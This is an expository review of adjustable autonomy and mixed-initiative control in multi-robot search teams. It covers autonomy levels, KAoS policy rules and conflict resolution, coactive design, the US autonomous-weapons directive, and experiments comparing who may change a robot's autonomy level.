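# Adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative planning in multi-robot teams

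## What it means for people and robots to share decisions

Adjustable autonomy means that the division of decisions between people and robots can change during a mission. A person may steer a drone by hand for a minute and then leave it to find its own route. The change can come from the person, the drone's own software, or a separate program that plans for the whole team. In mixed-initiative planning, people and software both write the plan, and both may revise it once the robots are moving. Most of the research deals with teams that have more robots than people, such as teams of search drones or planetary rovers, where nobody can steer every machine at once.

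Suppose an earthquake has damaged a town and six drones are searching it. Two operators, people who each supervise one or more robots and can give them orders, sit side by side. One watches the camera feeds. The other works on a map that also shows the output of an automated planner, a program that matches drones to search tasks. In *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015) put pairs of volunteers in charge of a simulated team like this one and made some drones drop out without warning.

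Drone 4 fails in mid-flight while scanning a block of flats with drone 5, and it still had a bridge to inspect afterwards. The operator could pick a replacement on the map. The planner could compute a new assignment for the five remaining drones and send the operator a replan prompt, a signal that a plan is ready to consider. The drones could redistribute the tasks among themselves. Or drone 5 could send a help request, a robot's own call for a person to decide something or take over. A transfer of control passes the right to make one particular decision from one person or machine to another. Until someone makes the decision, nobody inspects the bridge and drone 5 may be hovering uselessly. This harm to the rest of the team is the decision's wait cost.

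Outside the laboratory, a team may lose a drone because someone decided to withdraw it. In the command structure that Ramchurn and colleagues worked from, tactical commanders assign tasks and pilots look after individual aircraft. A pilot who sees the weather turning can bring a drone home at short notice, regardless of the commander's plan.

### Four autonomy levels

An autonomy level, or mode, is the set of decisions that a robot makes for itself at a given moment. Goodrich and colleagues (2021) use a toaster to distinguish autonomy from automation. A toaster that runs for the same time, whatever the bread, is only automated. To be autonomous, it would have to sense how brown the toast is and act on that. The Southampton drone work of Ramchurn and colleagues has four autonomy levels.

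| Level | What a person specifies | What the drones work out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote steering | Where the drone flies, moment by moment, from its video feed | How to hold altitude and speed |
| Waypoints | The points to fly to | Speed, altitude and how to avoid obstacles |
| Region scanning | An area to cover | The paths of several drones over the area and, in some versions, which drones go |
| Self-allocation of tasks | A list of points and areas, with priorities if wanted | Which drone does what, and who takes over when a drone fails or the list changes |

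The level of autonomy determines what people must do when Drone 4 fails. Under self-allocation, no one needs to act, but under waypoints, no drone will visit the bridge until an operator adds it to a route. Drones in the same team can be at different levels at the same time.

The table ranks levels by how much a single command leaves open, which is one of several meanings of "level". In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, written for NASA in the late 1990s, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues also define levels by how many of a robot's subsystems run by themselves, how long it operates alone, and under what circumstances it will override manual control. A drone that flies its own route while a person aims its camera is high on one of these scales and low on another, so a single number for its autonomy leaves out a lot.

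### Control of a robot, authorship of a plan

Control of a robot and authorship of a plan can shift separately between people and machines. Control is the right to determine what a robot does next, and authorship is the right to decide which robot does which task and in what order. If an operator starts flying drone 5 manually to look through a window, control shifts but the plan stays the same. Authorship shifts if the planner writes a new assignment after drone 4 fails and the operator accepts it, though every drone may still be flying waypoints as before.

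The distinction follows Jiang and Arkin's (2015) taxonomy in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, which divides a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and classifies each phase by whether both the human and the robot may take charge of it. A team can share control of one phase without sharing the other two, but in practice the phases interfere with each other. While the operator is at the window, drone 5 falls behind schedule, which makes the plan on the map wrong. Ramchurn and colleagues warn that when several people can take over individual drones, the commanders who planned the mission may have to revise their plans continually.

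### Who may start a change

Under operator-initiated control, only the operator may change an autonomy level. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes such a mission with eight drones. The operator steers the whole group to the search area, switches to flying a single drone to find the places worth visiting, switches again to direct several drones to those places, and then steers the group home. In a delegation scheme, the operator also keeps the initiative, assigning whole tasks, for example by calling a stored "play", and leaving the details to the machine.

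Under machine-initiated control, only the robot or its software may change the level of autonomy. Many papers call this adaptive autonomy or adaptive automation. Under mixed-initiative control, both people and robots may change the level or propose a plan.

Jiang and Arkin set a stricter test, under which initiative is mixed only when each member of the team has the authority to seize it from the other. They complain that many systems called mixed-initiative are one-sided, because the human can take over from the robot but the robot can never take over from the human. Their test would exclude much current drone work. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term for a system that proposes actions which a human must authorise, so the two share planning but not execution. This looser usage seems more practical,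 provided that one asks each time which phase is mixed.

"Adjustable autonomy" is more confusing, because authors use it in both a broad and a narrow sense. For Dorais and colleagues, the person, another system or the robot itself may do the adjusting, so the term covers every scheme described above. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, reserve it for schemes in which only the supervisor changes the level. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, instead describe agents that vary their own autonomy, typically by passing a decision to a human. The definition affects how to interpret results. When Hardin and Goodrich found that mixed initiative beat "adjustable autonomy" in a simulated search, they provided evidence against letting only the supervisor change the level, not against changing levels during a mission.

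Researchers also use near-synonyms for "adjustable autonomy". Sellner, Heger and colleagues treat "sliding autonomy" as the same thing in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Ramchurn and colleagues prefer "flexible autonomy", and *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) uses "variable autonomy".

Designers can limit initiative, whether a person or a robot holds it. A policy is an explicit rule, kept outside the robot's program, that permits, forbids or requires an action, such as a ban on flying over the hospital. In a veto, a machine refuses, limits or overrides a person's command. Each additional party that can change something makes it harder for operators to keep track. An operator who believes that drone 5 is waiting for orders, when it has gone back to allocating its own tasks, suffers from mode confusion,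 a false belief about which level of autonomy a machine is in. When the drone then flies off, the operator experiences an automation surprise, which is machine behaviour that an operator did not expect.

### Why anyone wants the division to change

A fixed division would avoid much of this confusion, but it can't adjust as an operator's attention moves between robots. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) sketches how a robot's effectiveness falls as its operator neglects it. A remotely steered robot can be very effective, but it fails almost at once when the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective but keeps working at the same level. A robot following waypoints lies in between, doing well until the waypoints run out. The paper treats neglect as a kind of time delay. When an operator turns to another robot, control of the first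 one lags, much as radio delay slows control of a distant rover. The best level of autonomy for a robot therefore depends on how long it will have to wait for the operator, and with two operators and six drones, that changes from minute to minute.

These curves were a design argument, drawn before the experiments that would test them. When fully autonomous, the team's two robots could only wander about and map their surroundings. Robots have improved a lot since, but a recent field trial suggests that the need for attention still varies widely within one team. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) ran a mock lunar prospecting mission in a Swiss quarry, with one main operator in charge of the robots. One walking robot needed remote steering for 0.1% of the mission, but the level of autonomy that suited it would have left two others stuck. One of those needed remote steering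 for 12.4% of the mission, mostly to position its arm finely before a measurement, and the other for 17%, largely because of software trouble.

The other reason to share decisions is that people and planners are good at different things. A planner can compare many assignments quickly, but only on the variables its designers gave it. The planner in the Southampton work tries to minimise the time the drones take to finish their tasks, and it weighs travel time, the priority of each task and the suitability of each drone. It doesn't consider what a drone could observe on the way, so it may send one from the east to a task in the west when the operators would prefer one from the south because the ground along that route matters more. Coarse priority levels cause a similar failure, since the planner treats two tasks of nearly equal urgency as equally urgent.

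Human-factors researchers call this brittleness. The plan is good while the situation fits the designers' assumptions, but outside them it can be poor without any sign of trouble. Volunteers in the study noticed this, and one said of the planner, "It does not avoid areas we have already explored." Adding a variable for explored ground would fix that fault, but after an earthquake the operators will always know something else that the program has no variable for, such as a rumour about a cellar or a change in the weather.

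People have the context to make decisions but lack the time. Merritt and colleagues argue that the old model of one operator per vehicle stops working as fleets grow, because coordination takes more effort and a shared picture of the situation becomes harder to maintain. Operators in disaster work may also be exhausted. Jiang and Arkin cite accounts of responders going days without sleep because the first 48 hours are crucial for finding victims. Hardin and Goodrich describe human and robot abilities as complementary. In their search task, the human was better at concentrating on likely areas, and the robots were better at covering ground systematically.

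Handing a decision between a person and a robot is worthwhile only if the benefit of a better decision outweighs the delay and risk of the handover, so frequent handovers aren't necessarily good. Jiang and Arkin expect these handovers to be a weak point, as they are in hospitals, where errors in handing a patient from one team to the next have contributed to preventable injuries and deaths.

### From Mars rovers to language models

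Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed-initiative" to a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and they date its arrival in human-robot teams to 1997. Space agencies were interested for a practical reason. Dorais and colleagues explained that a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, which rules out steering a rover from Earth on long missions. Engineers could not yet build a rover that handled every situation alone, and Dorais and colleagues thought it simpler to build one that could call on a human for help. Researchers faced the same problem in office software around the same time. Scerri and colleagues tested their methods in a system that helped a research group with its daily activities. They criticized earlier schemes in which an agent handed a decision to a person once, rigidly, while the rest of the team suffered from the delay.

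From about 2005, the work moved to laboratories with many simulated or small robots and, increasingly, many human subjects. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) reported four experiments with 80 people. Hardin and Goodrich gave each supervisor 200 simulated search robots.

Mixed robot teams began working in rougher places around 2020. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams of up to 12 robots explored unknown caves with very poor communications. The quarry trial of Oberacker and colleagues is part of this line of work, and it included a case similar to that of drone 4. Before the final run, water damage disabled the only one of the five robots that could detect rocks automatically. The others carried on, but a person now had to mark the targets by hand, so a decision had moved from machine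 to human without anyone choosing to move it. The operator was busy for 78.2% of the mission, including 27.3 percentage points of active monitoring. Utilization, the usual measure of load, is the share of mission time spent on tasks, excluding monitoring. By that measure, the figure would be nearer 51%, or somewhat higher if the monitoring time included some of the marking.

The latest planners use language models. In *UAVGENT* (2026), an officer gives general instructions, and the model assigns each drone a point in a forest to inspect, sends it on if it finds nothing, and calls all the drones together once one locates the missing person. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single sentence into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. In *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (2026), by Fang, Yu and colleagues, an uncertain planner asks the person a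 short yes-or-no question instead of handing over control of the drone. In search-and-rescue tests, this needed far fewer interactions than asking about everything.

Such planners may reduce the brittleness described above, since an operator can mention the cellar in plain words. But Oberacker and colleagues decided against one for their robots because it depends on a continuous connection to remote computers. Earthquakes tend to break that connection, and a team that relies on a remote model then needs either a simpler planner on site or a person ready to take over assigning tasks.

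## Setting limits on what robots may decide for themselves

An operator who changes a drone's autonomy level during a search chooses from a range set beforehand. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing the level from setting the range. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into categories. One category covers how authority is shared during a mission, and another covers the fixed limits on that authority, including the human's power to override. Letting drone 5 find its own route falls under the first, while a rule that no drone flies over the hospital, whatever its autonomy level, falls under the second.

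### What a robot can do and what it may do

Jeffrey Bradshaw's group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida describes a robot's autonomy by sorting its actions in four ways. *Kaa* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2005) presents this as a "richer model for adjustable autonomy."

| Actions that are | Meaning | Example for drone 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within its capability | The drone has the hardware and software for them | It can film through a window but can't lift rubble |
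| Achievable | The drone can complete them in the present situation, alone or with help | It can't film the window while smoke covers it |
| Permitted | The rules allow them | It may film the flats but may not cross the hospital |
| Obligatory | The rules demand them | It must report a possible survivor |

A designer can therefore widen or narrow autonomy in several ways. A better camera adds to what drone 5 is capable of, and a second drone on the other side of the smoke adds to what is achievable, but both take time to arrange. Changing a permission or an obligation takes one edit, so these are the practical ones to adjust during flight.

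### Writing a policy

The group's tool for this is KAoS, a set of software services for writing, checking and enforcing policies. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* that a KAoS policy consists of an actor, an action and a constraint. This is narrower than in much of robotics, where "policy" often means a complete table of what to do in every state. An authorisation policy permits or forbids the action, and an obligation policy requires it or waives the requirement.

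Three policies for the earthquake mission might read as follows, with a priority number for each:

1. No drone may fly over the hospital. (Priority 10)
2. A drone whose battery falls below 25% must fly back to base. (Priority 5)
3. A drone may switch itself from waypoints to self-allocation if it has heard from no operator for two minutes. (Priority 5)

KAoS builds policies from an ontology, a machine-readable dictionary of kinds of actors, actions and places, instead of storing sentences like these. Each policy governs a class of actions from that dictionary, narrowed by properties such as who performs the action and where. In *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids members of one headquarters to send unencrypted messages to outsiders. The code for this rule fills half a page, but the person writing the policy only picks items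 from menus.

Because the rules refer to categories, they cover machines that join later. Johnson and colleagues contrast an order that robot X must beep before it moves with an order that all robots must give a warning before they move. The second order applies immediately to a new robot, which may flash its lights instead of beeping. All three policies would apply, without reprogramming, to a seventh drone delivered on the second day of the search.

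Whether the third policy limits machine-initiated control depends on a default setting. In KAoS, an administrator chooses, for each group of machines, whether to permit everything that no policy forbids or to forbid everything that no policy permits. Under the first default, the third policy has no effect, because drones could switch themselves to self-allocation without it. Under the second, switching to self-allocation is the only change of level that a drone may start by itself.

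### When two policies conflict

Suppose drone 3 is down to 24% battery and the hospital lies between it and the base. Policy 2 requires it to fly home, but policy 1 forbids part of that route. KAoS can detect three kinds of conflict: an action can be both permitted and forbidden, both required and waived, or, as here, both required and forbidden.

KAoS finds the clash when someone adds or changes a policy, long before drone 3 runs low. It sorts all the policies by precedence and compares each one with those below it. Two policies conflict if they are of opposing types and some possible action would fall under both. A theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences, makes the comparison, so it can deduce that "returning to base" is a kind of "flying" even though the two policies use different words.

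Rules with higher priority numbers take precedence, and among rules of equal priority, the most recently updated comes first. Uszok and colleagues thought this matched people's intuitions. But if two operators set rules of equal priority, the last one to edit a rule may win. The researchers planned to add other criteria, such as the rank of the person who imposed the rule.

KAoS then removes the losing policy and puts back as much of it as doesn't overlap with the winner. Each policy can be treated as a box with three dimensions: who acts, what they do and where. If the loser is L₁ × L₂ × L₃ and the winner is W₁ × W₂ × W₃, up to three pieces of the loser survive:

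- (L₁ \ W₁) × L₂ × L₃
- (L₁ ∩ W₁) × (L₂ \ W₂) × L₃
- (L₁ ∩ W₁) × (L₂ ∩ W₂) × (L₃ \ W₃)

Here "\" means "except" and "∩" means "in both". Policy 2 has the lower priority, so the other policy overrides it where they conflict. Every low-battery drone is a drone and every flight home is a flight, so the first two pieces are empty. The third consists of low-battery drones' flights home that stay outside the hospital's airspace. Drone 3 must still return, but it has to fly around that airspace.

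If the priorities were reversed, the other rule would override part of the ban, leaving two restrictions. Drones with enough battery could not fly over the hospital for any reason, and low-battery drones could fly over it only on the way home. KAoS keeps a link to the original of any policy it rewrites, so the full ban can be restored if the other rule is withdrawn.

The result is consistent but may not be sensible. If policy 2 had required a drone to fly straight back, the surviving part would contain no route for drone 3, which would then have no duty to return. Even under the better wording, drone 3 may not have enough charge for the detour. Returning would then be obligatory, permitted and within the drone's general capabilities, but not achievable. Comparing classes of action can't reveal this, because whether drone 3 can get back depends on the wind and its battery at the time.

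### Enforcing a policy and changing it during the mission

KAoS stores speed limits and no-go areas as policies separate from a robot's own code. Programmers usually build these limits into the code, where an operator can neither see nor change them. Each robot carries a Guard, a component that holds a local copy of the policies. When an operator or a planning program sends the robot a command, an enforcer intercepts it, describes it in the ontology's terms, checks it against the policies and blocks it or lets it through. The check takes about ten milliseconds, and commands that no policy covers pass without significant delay.

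Johnson and colleagues illustrate the need for such limits with an accident in which an uncrewed aircraft followed a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed limit, but the aircraft had no information about it. An enforcer with veto power could have blocked the command. Some researchers propose "ethical governors" that would have a similar veto over the actions of armed robots.

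When the network fails after an earthquake, a Guard can keep enforcing the rules from its local copy, but it can't receive new ones. If an operator adds the hospital ban at noon, a drone that lost contact ten minutes earlier will keep flying under the old rules.

If an enforcer lacks some detail of an action, KAoS assumes that a prohibition applies and that a permission doesn't. Uszok and colleagues chose this default for safety. It is probably safe for software that sends messages, because a blocked message does little harm, but it is less clearly safe for drones. A drone that lost its satellite position anywhere in town would be treated as being over the hospital, and blocking its movements would leave it hovering until the battery ran out.

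Obligations are harder to enforce than prohibitions, because software can block a forbidden action but can't prevent an omission. The version that Uszok and colleagues described could represent obligations and check them for conflicts, but not enforce them. Johnson and colleagues later demonstrated obligations on real robots in a mock Mars exploration for NASA. An astronaut told a robot to take a picture, but it had to move closer to do so, and a policy forbade it to move. One obligation made the robot report the failure, and another made it try to delegate the picture to a second robot after checking with the astronaut. A third obligation made the second robot beep before it set off. The robots' own programs covered only moving, beeping and taking a picture.

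The group also changed a rule mid-mission in a demonstration for the US Navy. One person supervised four wheeled robots that were looking for a clear lane for landing craft. Once they had found one, a new policy barred robots from the staging area, and they drove around it on their way back. Another policy required a network program to get the supervisor's approval before moving robots to restore lost communications, since this might alarm the supervisor or disrupt the search.

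These demonstrations show that an external rule can redirect a robot without new code. They included no comparisons, so they don't show whether operators using KAoS make fewer mistakes or finish sooner. Johnson and colleagues named quantitative measures as their next step. They excluded low-level control, such as balancing, from the method because it needs faster reactions.

### Rules that bend

In *Policy-Based Agent Directability* (2003), Karen Myers and David Morley of the research institute SRI International developed more graduated limits on autonomy than a fixed prohibition. A permission requirement means an agent must get a person's approval before taking a specified action, while a consultation requirement means it must let the person make a specified decision. An operator might require drones to get approval before they abandon a building with a possible survivor, and to let the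 operator choose which of two collapsed schools to search first. Electric Elves, the office system in which Scerri and colleagues tested their methods, also let users set safety constraints on their agents.

Kaa, short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy", goes further by letting software adjust the policies. Its designers intended it to use influence diagrams, which are graphs that link the available choices to uncertain events and to the value of each outcome. A program can use such a graph to calculate which choice has the highest expected benefit.

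Kaa could be applied to Drone 3, which lacks the charge to fly around the hospital. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detour has a 60% chance of ending in a crash in a crowded street, with a harm of 100, while crossing the hospital has a 2% chance of a collision with a rescue helicopter, with a harm of 1,000. The expected harms are 60 and 20, so Kaa would suspend the ban on crossing for this one flight. If a helicopter is on approach and the chance of collision rises to 20%, the expected harm of crossing is 200 and the ban should stand.

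Johnson and colleagues report a demonstration in which transport security robots had orders to keep out of a restricted area. When Kaa detected a fire there, it authorised a one-time override for the robots that could help. In a second use, Kaa changed the robots' permissions as the US government's threat level moved from green to yellow to red.

Kaa may make only the adjustments that human-defined policy allows, so a lot depends on how strictly people write that policy. The calculation for drone 3 depends on its estimate of the helicopter risk, and an estimate ten times too low would lift the ban when it was most needed. It seems wise to let software relax rules that exist for efficiency, but to require an operator's consent before it relaxes rules that protect people outside the mission.

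### Designing for interdependence

Some of the researchers behind KAoS came to doubt that designers should start by asking how much autonomy to give a robot. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) argue that raising a robot's autonomy can make the team worse if designers neglect how its members depend on one another. As the robot takes over more of the work, the person has fewer orders to give but also knows less about what the robot is doing, a loss the researchers call opacity.

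To test the idea, 24 students each worked with a software agent in a simulated building with nine rooms. The pair had to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order, and neither partner could see the other. Each student played under four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the student ordered every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block. At the highest, one command set the agent to work on the whole task. The agent never made a mistake in its own work, but the only thing it reported was that it had finished a task.

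The students found the agent less demanding at each higher level of autonomy, but also harder to follow and predict. Both trends were statistically significant. Average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.20). The researchers add that 83% of the students were not at their fastest with the most autonomous agent, though with four conditions chance alone would give 75%.

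The errors are better evidence. Both partners carried blocks of the same colour almost only at the highest level, which wasted one partner's trip. The agent also got in the student's way at doorways far more often at that level. It was busier than at any other level, but the team did about the same amount of work.

The experiment supports only the conclusion that autonomy without communication causes people and machines to get in each other's way. The researchers deliberately left out nearly all communication. They ran no condition in which a highly autonomous agent told its partner what it was about to do, so they didn't test their remedy.

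That remedy is coactive design, in which the designer first identifies where people and robots need something from each other, then works out what each must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other's work. The designer decides what the robot should do alone only after this. For example, when drones 4 and 5 scan the flats together, the operator needs to know which floors each has covered and which it will scan next, and must be able to send either one back to a window. A designer cannot tell whether a drone provides any of this just from knowing that it operates at the level of region scanning.

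The objection is stronger against scales of autonomy than against policies. Obliging the agent to announce which block it was going to fetch would probably have prevented most of the duplicated trips, and the robots in the Mars demonstration already had to report their failures. Policies can specify what team members must do for one another if the designer has first worked out what they need.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

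Armed forces also set limits on autonomy. In the United States, the main text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms such as the six search drones, but its requirements for operators' displays and controls would suit them well. The interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off.

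These clauses set no standard for how fast a function must switch off or how prominently a display must show a change. Another clause is closer to a transfer of control. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for certain defensive and non-lethal uses. Reviewers therefore consider the most autonomous mode the designers intend, even if operators would rarely select it.

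Intention matters because capability and permission often differ. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. In Bradshaw's terms, the drone is capable of the last step but not permitted to take it, and a policy change could permit it without any change to the hardware.

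The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may soon change, or may have changed already. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on June 8 that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A White House memorandum, apparently the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security urged the Pentagon to tighten the directive's definitions instead of rewriting the whole document. The 90 days would have run out in early September, so designers who rely on the 2023 clauses should check whether a newer version has replaced them.

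## Choosing who may change a robot's level of autonomy

Policies can set the range of autonomy levels available to drone 5, but they don't determine who changes its level during the search. That authority can belong to the two operators, to the drone or the software that monitors the mission, or to the operators jointly with the drone or software. Each arrangement needs something to trigger a change and has its own drawbacks.

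| Who may change the level | What can trigger a change | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | An order, such as a menu choice or a spoken command | The operator's time, and idle drones when the operator overlooks them |
| Machine only | A mission event, a drop in the operator's performance, or a measured or predicted rise in workload | Changes the operator didn't expect or want, and no use of what only the operator knows |
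| Both | Any of these | Some of each cost, plus the risk that operator and drone undo each other's changes |

### Why sharing the choice can help

Hardin and Goodrich made the most direct comparison of the three. They gave each supervisor 200 simulated robots and ten minutes to find five people missing in a wilderness. Ten items from each person's backpack lay nearby as clues, among hundreds of irrelevant objects. Pictures of whatever the robots found went into a queue, and the supervisor kept or rejected each one.

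The robots had three levels of autonomy. At the high level, they chose an area, swept it with 30 metres between searchers and moved on to another. At the medium level, they searched 6 metres apart around a backpack item until the supervisor confirmed a sighting of the missing person. At the low level, they swept an area that the supervisor had drawn and then waited for orders.

Under machine-initiated control, the supervisor only sorted pictures. Whenever the supervisor kept a backpack item, some robots switched to the medium level and closed in on it, so a human judgement still triggered the change. Under operator-initiated control, the supervisor drew search areas, assigned robots to them and changed levels from a menu. Mixed-initiative control combined the two. The supervisor could draw and assign areas, but the robots also closed in on confirmed items by themselves and chose a new area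 when they ran out of work.

In a first experiment, 12 participants completed 48 trials with either 200 or 400 distracting objects on the map. With 400 objects, pictures waited much longer to be sorted. The average wait rose from 511 to 2,059 simulator time steps under mixed initiative, and from 926 to 1,726 under operator-initiated control. But no scheme was significantly better than another at finding people at either workload.

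The schemes did differ in a second experiment, in which 18 people completed 72 trials, all at a high workload. Hardin and Goodrich slowed the robots and halved their chance of spotting an object, which made coarse sweeps less reliable and the supervisor's judgement more valuable. Some supervisors also had a map with five likely areas shaded, one of them wrong.

| Result of the second experiment | Machine only | Operator only | Both |
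|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second | About 57% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Ground covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time steps to sort a picture | 163 | 923 | 550 |
| Share of time robots sat idle | None | 18% | None |

The probability of success is calculated by combining the chance that a missing person was in an area with the chance that robots passing through would spot them. Mixed initiative only tied with operator-initiated control in the number of people actually found. Its advantage was clearer in the supervisors' workload, as they spent less effort managing robots and sorted pictures about 40% faster.

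Hardin and Goodrich concluded that mixed initiative did best regardless of the supervisor's expertise or workload. The shaded map made little difference to most results, which supports the claim about expertise, though having a map is a narrow kind of expertise. The claim about workload is weaker. No approach did best on the main measures in the experiment that varied workload, so the evidence for mixed initiative comes from the experiment that kept workload constant.

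They also set two conditions for mixed initiative to work. Robots must be able to make progress in most circumstances without waiting for a person, and the interface must let the supervisor quickly understand and change what several robots are doing and plan to do. In their closing discussion, they add that people and robots must have complementary abilities.

The first condition matters more for six drones than for 200 robots. If one robot in 200 waits for orders, the search loses half a percent of its capacity, but if drone 5 waits, the search loses a sixth. The operator's mistakes also do more harm with six drones. Supervisors in the experiment often sent robots to distant areas when others were closer, but the wasted travel had little effect on the search because so many robots were still working.

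### Robots that nobody is watching

*Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same university, reported four experiments on what happens to robots while their operator is busy elsewhere. It distinguished two styles of management. In the sequencing style, the operator attends to one robot at a time and neglects the rest. In the playbook style, the operator gives one high-level order to a group of robots, which work out how to coordinate.

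Eleven people played a game of tag in which three robots chased three opponents. Two robots had to be close to the same opponent to tag it. At random intervals, Tetris replaced the robots on the screen, and the player could not see or command them until the Tetris game ended. These interruptions built periods of neglect into the experiment.

In the simplest version of the game, the player steered every robot. Other versions let the player order a robot to wander or to follow an opponent. Some also let robots change behaviour by themselves. A robot without orders began to wander, a wandering robot that met an opponent followed it, and a stuck robot freed itself. Letting both players and robots change behaviour tended to shorten the game.

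Two versions added an order that sent the whole team to one place. In one, the robots stopped on arrival and waited. Few players used the order, and the robots achieved little while the player was away. In the other, each robot chose a new behaviour on arrival, and more players used the order. Compared with the best version without team orders, these robots met opponents less often while the player was attending to them, but much more often during the interruptions. The players seem to have used their time to make plans that kept working while they were away.

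For the earthquake mission, this suggests that an order such as "all drones to the school" should include what each drone does once it arrives. The evidence is weak, however, because the versions differed in several ways at once and Goodrich and colleagues offered only general observations about them.

In a second experiment, some operators changed how they managed their robots in a way that no list of autonomy levels would have captured. Each of the 23 participants guided three robots to a series of goals, and a mathematical model predicted how long this would take if they served the robots in turn. In the most complex environment, participants who steered at least two robots remotely finished faster than the model predicted. They spread the robots out, guided whichever one was near a goal and ignored distant goals, rather than serving each robot in turn. The paper compares this to zone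 defence in sport. Goodrich and colleagues concluded that a scheme for adjusting autonomy should let operators change their management style as well as each robot's level of autonomy.

The other two experiments concern the interface. Sixteen people guided a robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They took significantly longer to notice that the robot had stopped when they set waypoints than when they steered it remotely, but an alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference. An operator who raises a drone's level of autonomy to free up attention therefore needs an alert when the drone gets into trouble.

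In the last experiment, 30 people planned coordinated arrivals for three robots crossing dangerous ground. Some displays showed only the arrival times, the risks or both, while another showed a map on which people could alter a robot's path. People found the task harder with the map and made riskier plans. To convey several robots' intent quickly, a display may therefore need to show less about each robot and more about the quantities that link them.

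### When the person alone does better

*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, by Nam, Li and colleagues, found the reverse of Hardin and Goodrich's ranking. In the study, 20 people looked for 100 hidden targets with 32 simulated robots that moved as a flock. Each person ran three five-minute trials under each of three schemes. In the manual scheme, the person set the flock's heading with a stroke of the mouse. In the automatic scheme, a search algorithm set the heading and the person could only watch.

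In the mixed scheme, control could switch from manual to automatic search or back. If the flock found three targets or fewer in 15 seconds, the screen showed a warning. After ten more seconds of poor results, the system recommended a switch and began a ten-second countdown. If the person did nothing, the system made the switch, which the person could then reverse.

People found an average of 74.3 targets under manual control, 66.4 under the mixed scheme and 55.6 under the automatic one. The automatic scheme was the least demanding, but the mixed scheme did not significantly reduce workload compared with manual control.

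The mixed scheme seems to have gained nothing from its switches. Its users spent 38% of the time in automatic search. At the automatic scheme's rate for that share of the mission and the manual scheme's rate for the rest, they would have found about 67 targets, almost exactly what they did find. This is probably because the trigger detected poor results without estimating whether the other mode would do better, so it could move a person who had done poorly for half a minute to a search algorithm that was worse on average. Users rarely corrected for this, since they almost never switched modes without a recommendation from the system.

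The two studies also differ in how scarce the operator's attention was. One mouse stroke redirected the whole flock, so no robot had to wait for instructions. Hardin and Goodrich's supervisors had to direct many groups, and they benefited more from robots that could carry on alone. Six drones searching separate buildings are more like Hardin and Goodrich's robots, even though a team of six is much closer in size to the flock of 32 than to their 200.

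People also trusted the manual scheme most, giving it an average rating of 5.1 on a scale from −10 to +10, compared with 4.0 for the mixed scheme and 2.6 for the automatic one. Nam and colleagues suggest that people disliked being unable to control the swarm. Within the mixed scheme, trust did not differ significantly between manual and automatic search, so being able to take over may matter more to people than doing it.

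### Letting software decide when help is needed

When the system itself changes the level of autonomy, it often responds to the operator's condition instead of the robot's. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists possible triggers: mission events, the operator's performance, physiological signals, models of the operator, and combinations of these. In the earthquake search, for example, an aftershock could switch all six drones to self-allocation. That rule is simple, but it works only for events the designers foresaw and doesn't account for how the operators are coping.

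Measuring the operator addresses the second problem, but designers usually want to respond to workload, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that this concept is hard to make concrete. Many experiments use performance as a substitute because it is easier to measure.

In the main experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues, 16 people handled a simulated drone, a ground vehicle and radio messages while watching a map for icons that moved. Each mission lasted five minutes. In one condition, people worked without aid. In another, software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through. In the performance-triggered condition, the software did so only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map.

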